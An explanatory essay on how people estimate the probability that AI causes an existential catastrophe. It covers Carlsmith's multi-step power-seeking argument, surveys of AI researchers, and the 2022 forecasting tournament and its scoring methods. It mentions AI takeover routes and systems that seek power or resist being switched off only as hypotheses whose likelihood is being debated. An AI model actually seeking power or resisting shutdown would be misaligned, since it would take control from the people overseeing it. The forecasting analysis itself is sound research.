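In an appendix to the report, Carlsmith merged his six claims into three: the systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is about 5%, as it was with six claims. He thought this was only a weak check, since he had grown used to thinking in six steps and may have chosen numbers that fitted his earlier answer.

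Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, answered the three-claim version with 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. He and Carlsmith used the same three claims, but their overall estimates differed by a factor of 17. This is the best evidence that the number of steps doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Soares suspected that even 77% was too low because of the fallacy, but no choice of format would have brought Carlsmith's 20% for the last claim near Soares's 95%.

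In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some claims do require many things to go a certain way. His example was the prediction that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought such a claim should be estimated in parts, because compressing it or forecasting it in one go can hide how many separate things have to happen. He thought each argument should be divided where it naturally divides, and that anything linking the steps, such as general incompetence, should be a step of its own.

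He also doubted that the missed routes mattered much. Nearly every route to an AI takeover involves capable systems, enormous damage and the loss of human control, so those claims exclude very few routes. He did not think that routes without strong incentives or hard alignment problems made up close to half of the risk.

Soares's preferred remedy was to break survival into steps as well. He thought humanity needs several things to go right, so a fair comparison would multiply those probabilities too. But this method has the opposite bias. If survival requires three things and a cautious person gives each one 50%, survival gets 12.5% and catastrophe 87.5%. Carlsmith replied that the result then depends almost entirely on whether humanity needs all three, which is far from certain.

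*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing separate routes to disaster can make an estimate too high. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of disaster, but if the right figure for each is 2%, the total is only 18%. Someone can keep adding routes to get a high answer, or keep adding steps to get a low one.

### Checking against a direct estimate

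As a simple precaution, forecasters can also estimate the overall probability directly and compare it with the product of their six answers. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall probability of 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while the median of their direct estimates was 1%. The superforecasters also answered a survey question about whether their two figures differed, and in which direction.

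Both gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but they could have other causes. Kokotajlo's 65% may include routes to catastrophe outside the six-step chain. The superforecasters' two figures could differ even if each of them multiplied correctly, because the product of the median step estimates need not equal the median of their individual products.

A direct estimate isn't automatically better than the product of the steps. It may come from a general feeling of alarm or from friends' opinions. If Ana multiplies her steps and gets 5% but her direct estimate is 15%, she should look for a step whose probability she would raise, or a route to catastrophe she left out. If she can't find either, she has some reason to lower the 15%. The decomposition is useful even if its product is wrong, because it shows her which belief she would have to change.

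### Later revisions and later attempts

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that raised his estimate to more than 10%. Earlier timelines alone can't explain the change. If he had become certain that APS systems would be possible by 2070 and kept his other figures, the product would have risen only to 7.9%. If he had also become certain about incentives, it would have reached 9.9%. So he must have become more pessimistic about a later claim or given more weight to routes outside the chain.

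The 9.9% is also useful to a present-day reader who already accepts the first two claims. It is the product of Carlsmith's 2021 figures for the remaining four, and most of the argument is now about those.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) examined the evidence for a set of claims closely related to Carlsmith's, and added the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. Carlsmith cut his report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection that Greaves and Thorstad co-edited.

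The blogger Liam Robins used a longer chain to estimate his p(doom), the informal name for a person's credence in an AI-caused existential catastrophe. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) gave a probability to each of eleven reasons for doubting that AI would destroy humanity. In the sequel, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, he recalls that these gave him an "inside view" of around 37.5%, which felt far too high. He then adjusted for biases and for factors the model had left out, which lowered his estimate to 3.38% by the sequel's account. The adjustment changed his answer by a factor of 11, so it explains his low first figure more than the eleven reasons do. His example also shows that a long chain doesn't always give a lower number than its author finds plausible.

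Carlsmith gave a newer figure in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that the technology such companies are building has a "significant (read: double-digit)" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He added that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that working through the most promising plan he knew of had made him more pessimistic.

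Carlsmith gave no new probabilities for the six claims. The new figure is not directly comparable with the old one because it has no deadline and isn't limited to systems that seek power on their own. He put a number beside "significant", as Budescu recommends for the climate panel, but "double-digit" is a very wide range. It spans the American intelligence directive's terms from "very unlikely" to "almost certain".

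## Surveys of AI researchers

Ord and Carlsmith published their estimates, but most researchers never do, so surveys are the usual way to find out what the others think. Some surveys have gone to specialists in AI risk and others to thousands of AI researchers in general. The median answers range from 5% to 30%.

### Rob Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Most belonged to MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) explains that both questions asked for the chance that the value of the future "will be drastically less than it could have been." The first question gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second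 as "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

For the first question, Bensinger told people to compare our future with that of a similar world that put a huge effort into safety research before advanced AI arrived, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years. Someone who thinks AI would remain dangerous even after that research should give a lower answer to the first question than to the second.

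Forty-four people replied, about 38% of those asked. The median answers to the two questions were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Among the answers he quotes, the lowest pair is 1.9% and 2%, and the highest is 98% and 96%.

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organizations would assign a probability of more than 10% to a claim much like the one in his first question. Of the 19 researchers in the survey who named one of the five, only 11 did, or 58%. However, at least two of the other eight answered exactly 10%, so whether his prediction held depends partly on whether the threshold is "more than 10%" or "10% or more". Counting those answers raises the share to at least 68%. Among technical safety researchers alone, it rises from 10 out of 15 to at least 12 out of 15, which is the 80% he predicted.

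### What the respondents could not express

Many respondents added that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable, or might change with more thought. One gave ranges of 10–50% for the first question and 10–90% for the second. Bensinger left that person off his chart, which plotted single points.

Others had a definite view but couldn't tell which event to estimate. One person, who answered 20% to both questions, pointed out that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been might be a ruined world or a wonderful one that could have been better. The 20% was a compromise between these two readings. Another answered 50% to the second question, but noticed that this included worlds in which humanity misses the best futures because nobody ever builds advanced AI. On a narrower reading, the same person's answer was about 15%.

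A third respondent's answer fell from 56% to 38% when they took the second question literally. The people who deploy an AI system may have bad intentions, and then the world could be better off if the system ignores them. Even the most pessimistic respondent quoted would have gone from 96% to about 85% if "unintended" excluded disasters caused by developers who didn't care.

One respondent answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, reasoning that technical research is necessary but far from sufficient. Judged by the first answer alone, this person would seem typical of the respondents, but the second answer alone would put them among the most alarmed.

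*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) describes a similar survey, sent nine months before Bensinger's to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, many at the same organizations. Seventy-five replied. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. One of the organizers remarked that these figures should, if anything, have been higher than Bensinger's, because their question didn't specify how AI would cause the catastrophe. However, the median was lower than the medians for Bensinger's two questions, which were 20% and 30%.

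The two surveys defined the catastrophe differently and reached different people, which may explain much of the gap. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Bensinger's post, compared his results with earlier estimates and suggested several small effects, including chance. The commenter also suggested that people may give lower figures when their names are attached, and that Bensinger's respondents may have been influenced by knowing that he was asking. Bensinger had already raised this last possibility, since many of them knew he thought the risk was high.

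### The AI Impacts surveys

Specialists in AI risk are an unusual group, because people who think the danger is negligible rarely choose to work on it. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys researchers who publish in the main AI conferences and journals, whatever they work on. Katja Grace has led four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) against what she considers common misunderstandings.

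The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents (Grace et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered this version, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

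AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median probability for extinction or disempowerment was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

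Richard Hanania gives the quartiles for this round in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* A quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, half answered 10% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more, and some answered as high as 100%. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, so an outsider has no consensus to trust.

### Round numbers, medians and means

The median doubled between the last two rounds, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. This can happen when respondents choose round numbers. Suppose 48 out of 100 researchers answer 10% or more, and the other 52 answer 5% or less, many of them exactly 5%. The median is 5%. If three researchers move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only 0.15 percentage points.

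A few different answers could also have shifted the real median. In the combined 2024 answers, 51% of respondents gave 10% or above, so the median would have been below 10% if two in a hundred had said 5% instead. It is therefore misleading to say that AI researchers have doubled their estimate of extinction risk, although some of them may well have become more worried.

The most worried respondents pull the mean far above the median. If the lower three quarters of respondents all gave the highest answers consistent with Hanania's quartiles, they would contribute only about 9 points to the mean of 18.3%. The top quarter must contribute the rest, at least half of the total, so their answers must average at least 37%.

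Neither the mean nor the median describes a view that most of these researchers hold, and which one to use depends on the purpose. The mean is the right probability for someone who will trust a single respondent chosen at random, while the median is the middle respondent's answer.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked different people different versions of the extinction question. In 2023 the median answer was 5% both for the version with no date and for a version limited to the next hundred years. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports both figures but calls them means. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger falls within the century, or they may have paid little attention to the period.

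Across the versions, the share of people who gave at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, so at least one version had a median of 10% or more, at least twice that of the other two. That version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI advances could cause these outcomes, so its probability should be no higher than the probability that AI advances cause them at all. People often find an event more probable when the question describes how it could happen. AI Impacts nevertheless described the answers to its different wordings as consistent, in a post quoted by the news site DailyAI. The answers are consistent enough to tell whether researchers typically say 5% or 50%, but not whether they say 5% or 10%.

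The organizers of a public event at Harvard adapted the AI Impacts question for their audience and got much higher answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Event caused by AI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | AI safety and governance researchers | existential catastrophe | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | specialists in long-term AI risk | future drastically worse, from too little safety research | 20% | about 30% |
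| Bensinger, 2021 | the same people | future drastically worse, from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | published AI researchers | extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | published AI researchers | extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |
| Harvard event | audience, before the event | extinction or severe disempowerment, AI "unimpeded" | 40–60% | 50.5% |

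People who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most, and they answered more than two years after the 2023 researchers. The organizers also changed the question by adding the word "unimpeded" in parentheses and having people choose a range instead of writing a number. If "unimpeded" means that nobody restricts AI development, the answer is a conditional probability. A researcher who expects governments to step in could answer 5% to the AI Impacts question and 30% to the Harvard one without changing her mind.

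AI Impacts also tests how wording affects forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave half of the respondents fixed-year questions, which ask how probable an event is by a given year, and the other half fixed-probability questions, which ask in what year the event will reach a given probability. If Ana thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of happening by 2047, she should answer "50%" to one question and "2047" to the other. In earlier rounds, though, people given fixed years tended to forecast later dates. AI Impacts therefore combines both kinds of answer, which balances the two biases but doesn't show which kind was closer to what people believed.

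A larger discrepancy concerns automation. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. In the 2024 round, the years were 2042 and 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, and "automatable" means only that machines could do the work, whether or not employers use them. It is therefore hard to see why occupations would take another 56 years. AI Impacts acknowledges that the two questions "got very different answers", and has no full explanation.

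Readers can also mistake the answer to a well-worded question for the answer to a different one. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the rapid scenario, then corrected it after a critic objected, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*. The two are different because an expert can expect 23% of her colleagues to choose the rapid scenario while being almost certain that it won't happen.

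### The researchers who don't reply

About nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. This matters little if their views are like those of the researchers who did. Of those who replied, 51% answered 10% or more. If researchers who would give that answer were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up only 34% of those invited. If they were half as likely to reply, perhaps because they are tired of the subject, they would make up 68%.

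In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups and found that most were similar. This is reassuring about groups the organizers could identify in advance, but they couldn't check whether worried people were more likely to respond, because they didn't know how worried the nonrespondents were. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of a different bias, which is that these surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Such people might expect powerful systems soon and still think they will be safe.

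Portfolio notes that the surveys also probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts draws its names from conferences where those companies publish less and less. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies and universities, and found the academics more skeptical that AI could drive explosive growth by improving itself. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. These interviews suggest that including more company researchers would make the survey's dates earlier, but they don't show how those researchers would answer the question about extinction.

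Other critics object to the survey's organizers, AI Impacts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the group has received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers who had supported campaigns about existential risk from AI. Some researchers suspect that this influenced how the survey framed its extinction questions. The funding is a reason to examine the wording, but it doesn't show that the wording led respondents to give higher probabilities.

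### Did they have a number before anyone asked?

Interpreting any of these figures as a credence assumes that respondents had one to report. Many may never have thought about the probability of extinction before they saw the question, and may have made up a number in a few seconds.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that respondents' answers to the two automation questions show they were not thinking very hard. He asks what they think 2048 will look like if machines can do everything better than people by 2047. Their answers seem to imply that the world will leave such machines mostly unused for generations. He suspects they assumed life would continue at its normal pace. If he is right, their extinction figures deserve little weight, because those estimates depend on what such machines would do to the world.

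The concerns researchers raise unprompted also suggest that most weren't thinking much about the probability of extinction, and that many had no number ready. Portfolio cites a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a researcher may give extinction a 10% probability but worry more about false information, which is already spreading.

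Respondents' policy preferences fit their extinction estimates loosely at best. In the 2024 round, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and 29% preferred the current speed. Since 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment, at least 14% must have given that answer and still not wanted a slower pace, assuming much the same people answered both questions. Some may think that slowing down wouldn't make anyone safer, or that the benefits justify the risk. Others may have written down 10% without relating it to their other beliefs. However, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, as one would expect if they took their answers seriously.

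Comparisons over time are just as hard to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, as the public started using chatbots, respondents moved their date for machines that outperform people at every task 13 years closer, but their typical answers about extinction hardly changed. They could have had settled views that didn't depend on the date, or 5% could equally be what people write when they think something is unlikely but don't want to dismiss it. On a related question, the share who gave at least 10% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from such machines fell from 48% to 38%. But each round surveyed different people, and the 2023 round drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, so neither comparison shows whether any individual's answer was stable.

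A number made up on the spot can still be informative. Someone asked how many dentists work in Lisbon may have no figure in mind, but can reject ten and ten million and settle on a few thousand. A researcher who has never considered extinction may similarly reject both one in a billion and 90%, and write 5%. If she could as easily have written 2% or 10%, her answer is only a rough guide to her beliefs, and a colleague's answer of 8% is weak evidence that the two disagree.

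Averaging removes much of this roughness if the errors are random. With 1,321 answers and a mean of 16.2%, the standard error of the mean is at most about one percentage point, however widely the answers are spread. But averaging doesn't remove shared errors. If a phrase in the question makes most people answer higher, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The surveys are therefore good evidence that many AI researchers don't regard the risk as negligible, but only weak evidence that the typical credence is 10% rather than 5%.

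Surveyors could test whether researchers have settled credences by asking them the same questions again a month later, without showing them their first answers. They could also ask for the probability of catastrophe by 2050 and, several pages later, by 2100. A respondent who gives the earlier date a higher probability does not have a consistent view. If a respondent's answers vary, a one-to-one interview can establish whether she changed her mind or understood the question differently.

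### Familiarity with the arguments

Having a considered view also depends on knowing the arguments. Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that only 21% of the AI experts in Severin Field's 2025 survey had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Carlsmith's argument that AI systems may have reason to seek power whatever their goals. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

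Researchers who knew more of the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Intelligibberish takes this to mean that most researchers are unworried because they haven't studied the question. But the same pattern would appear if researchers who were already worried sought out the arguments, or if those who found the arguments unconvincing stopped reading before they learned the vocabulary. Not knowing a term is also weak evidence of not knowing the idea, since a researcher may have worked out for herself that a system can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off.

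If learning the arguments raises people's estimates, the AI Impacts median would rise as more researchers encountered them, perhaps towards the 20% and 30% of Bensinger's specialists. The superforecasters who studied Carlsmith's report are a counterexample, because their median answer was still 1%. A survey could test the explanation by giving a random half of its respondents a short, fair summary of the arguments on both sides before the extinction question. Respondents would not have chosen whether to read the summary, so any difference between the halves beyond what chance would produce would be due to it.

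## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People who answer a survey about extinction may spend only a few minutes on the question, and they earn nothing extra for a better answer. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament from June to October 2022 to get more considered estimates. In it, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, argued with each other and revised their answers.

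About half of the participants were superforecasters. The others were experts on particular dangers, mostly from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate the risk of biological catastrophes, describes the procedure. Participants first made their own forecasts, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated and forecast again.

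Participants could win prizes for explaining their forecasts in ways that persuaded others and made the others' forecasts more accurate. They could also earn money for accuracy, which had to be measured in an unusual way for questions about 2100.

### What the two groups forecast

The tournament defined "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The overall medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the AI medians come from a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The experts in the AI rows are the 30 or so who specialized in AI.

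| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

A permanent world dictatorship would count as neither catastrophe nor extinction in the tournament. Ana would therefore have answered 3% to the extinction question instead of her usual 10%, which puts her between the two groups. Comparing the superforecasters' 1% with Toby Ord's one in six exaggerates their disagreement, because Ord's figure includes lasting disasters that leave survivors and covers another 20 years.

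The definition also changes which danger looks worst. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

The two groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future.

| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
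|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Organizers asked everyone how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters' estimates of the risk were low. In the practical sense of "likely", meaning probable enough to act on, the two groups agreed more than they did in their probability estimates.

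### Few minds changed

The organizers hoped to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and reach a consensus, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts. They didn't get one, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Some participants partly blamed the format. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and then, as far as they could remember, often waiting more than a week for feedback. By then they had forgotten most of their reasoning. Most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted to set up calls to find out what people were assuming, and doubted that comment threads were enough.

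Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter suggested that the experts who joined such an odd project were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments that humanity could go extinct. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' medians may therefore be higher than those of their professions as a whole.

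In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a psychological explanation, that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views and did so more freely when no outcome would soon embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also found that these people overestimated how worried the others were.

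Moderate forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100 are weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it is far more capable would also make them. Overestimating how much the others worried is better evidence, since someone can expect a disaster without expecting other people to agree.

Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap between the superforecasters' and AI experts' forecasts. After the tournament, the organizers asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. AGI here means AI that can cheaply replace human labor or transform the world as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption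 and six times with it.

### Why an honest forecast of extinction is hard to reward

On ordinary questions, forecasters find out how well they did. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that the site ranks people by how much more accurate their forecasts were than the crowd's. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared error that Friedman and colleagues used, on which lower is better. If Ana's credence is p and she reports q, she expects a score of

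p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Ana's report doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so she does best by reporting her true credence. A scoring formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. With a credence of 10%, she expects a score of 0.09 if she says 10% and 0.13 if she says 30%.

Without the squaring, the score would be the absolute difference between Ana's probability and the outcome. She would then expect a score of 0.18 if she reported the 10% she believes, but only 0.10 if she reported zero. Because lower scores are better, anyone paid under this formula would have a reason to report a small risk as zero.

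Even a proper scoring rule fails to reward honest forecasts of extinction. Ana would not get her score until 2101, and she could be paid only if humanity had survived. Her Brier score would then be q², so if she wants the money, her best report is zero, whatever she believes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, conclude that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to producing useful forecasts of such risks, partly because feedback on accuracy is so slow.

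The Brier score also gives people little reason to be careful with tiny probabilities. Suppose Ana will lose $1,000 multiplied by her score. If her credence is one in a million and she reports one in a thousand, her answer is a thousand times too high, but the error costs her only about a tenth of a cent in expectation. Even if someone could settle the payment on time, avoiding that loss wouldn't be worth a minute's thought.

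### Paying people to predict each other

For forecasts about years after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the median forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts. The closer these predictions were to the actual medians, the higher the score. Suppose Ana puts the probability of extinction at 3% and predicts medians of 1% for superforecasters and 5% for experts. If the actual medians are 1% and 6%, she scores well, and the organizers can pay her without waiting until 2100.

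Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might reward accuracy about the world as well as about other people. If each team expects the others to aim for the truth, it should predict the most accurate answer it can find. The truth is then a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

Some experimental evidence supports scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned forecasters to different scoring methods on questions whose answers would become known. Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

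But a method that works on questions that resolve soon may not work on extinction. When people have good evidence and expect others to read it correctly, they can predict each other's answers by estimating the truth. When the evidence is thin, they can do so just as well by choosing a famous number. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, and four of them were 5%. A participant who expected everyone else to stay near 5% could predict about 5% without believing it. If the whole group made the same mistake, a participant would score better by predicting that mistake than by predicting the truth.

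The score also doesn't directly reward people for reporting their own forecasts honestly. In the example, Ana's payment depends on her 1% and 5%, so she could change her own forecast from 3% to 30% without affecting it. Reciprocal scoring gives her a reason to learn what others think and why, which may improve her own forecast, but it doesn't pay her to report the improved forecast.

Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people, though, which weakens this as a reason to trust the low figures. Hadshar adds that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who are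 a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. They may just know their friends' opinions.

People also tend to assume that others think as they do. If everybody did this, those whose own views were near the medians would score best without special insight. That would help explain why very worried participants did badly. It wouldn't fully explain why the best scorers' own views were below the medians of both groups, so their scores may reflect some skill. Whether that skill extends to predicting extinction is unknown.

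### Five percent, or one in 15 million

The institute also asked 912 college graduates outside the tournament the extinction questions. When they answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". It also showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning during one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate for human extinction from any cause by 2100 fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million.

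The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One thought that a series of very improbable examples would lower people's answers. Another thought that the format alone would lower them, because people see "one in a million" when they read about lotteries and percentages when they read about elections. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving one group percentages with very improbable examples and another group a 1-in-X question with ordinary examples, such as a die landing on five.

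It is unclear which answer is the respondents' credence. One in 15 million is hard to defend as an estimate, because Ord's figure for asteroids and comets alone is one in a million per century. But respondents could still hold that credence, since most of the public has never looked up the risk from asteroids.

Comparisons are more revealing. Someone who puts the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 5% thinks it is 15,000 times as probable as their own death by lightning, while someone who puts it at one in 15 million thinks it is one-fiftieth as probable. An interviewer could ask which is more probable, extinction or death by lightning, without mentioning a number. The answer would be inconsistent with an estimate of one in 15 million if the person chose extinction, and with 5% if they chose lightning.

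Neither number is likely to be most respondents' credence. Many seem to believe only that extinction is improbable but can't be ruled out. Such people tend to write a small whole number on a percentage scale, and a much smaller number after reading about lightning and presidents. Their credence could be described as imprecise, meaning a range of probabilities instead of a single one, but a range that included both medians would run from one in 15 million to one in 20, which is too wide to help with most decisions.

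The experiment covered only the public. One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom already had considered views, and on superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller one would matter. If the 1-in-X question lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI by only a factor of a thousand, the result would be about one in 260,000. The surveys of AI researchers also asked for percentages, so the same doubt applies to their 5% and 10% estimates.

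### The spread behind a median

The tournament's medians don't show how widely participants disagreed about small probabilities. Among the 88 superforecasters, excluding a few who answered exactly zero, the highest probability given for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. The AI experts' answers for 2100 were less spread out, but for 2030 their highest answer was about 10 billion times their lowest.

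With answers like these, the result depends largely on how one combines them. Suppose five forecasters say 10%, 1%, 0.1%, one in a million and one in a billion. The median is 0.1% and the mean is 2.2%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is about 0.006%. If the most skeptical forecaster changes one in a billion to zero, the median stays the same and the mean barely moves, but the geometric mean falls to zero.

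People may not mean much by the difference between one in a billion and zero. Some who write zero think extinction is impossible, and others are just rounding. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, they would have to decide whether they mean zero. That answer receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, although nobody would survive extinction to apply it.

In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledges that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of improbable events and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. He still thinks recording the figures is useful because it gives people who disagree something definite to dispute.

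### The questions with known answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's short-run questions had resolved, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could check whether good forecasters had been more or less worried about extinction. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than the public. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

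Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
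| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four tests were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI by about 65 to one, but they are far from independent because improvements in the same language models drove all four results. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

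The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the results give no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried forecasters more.

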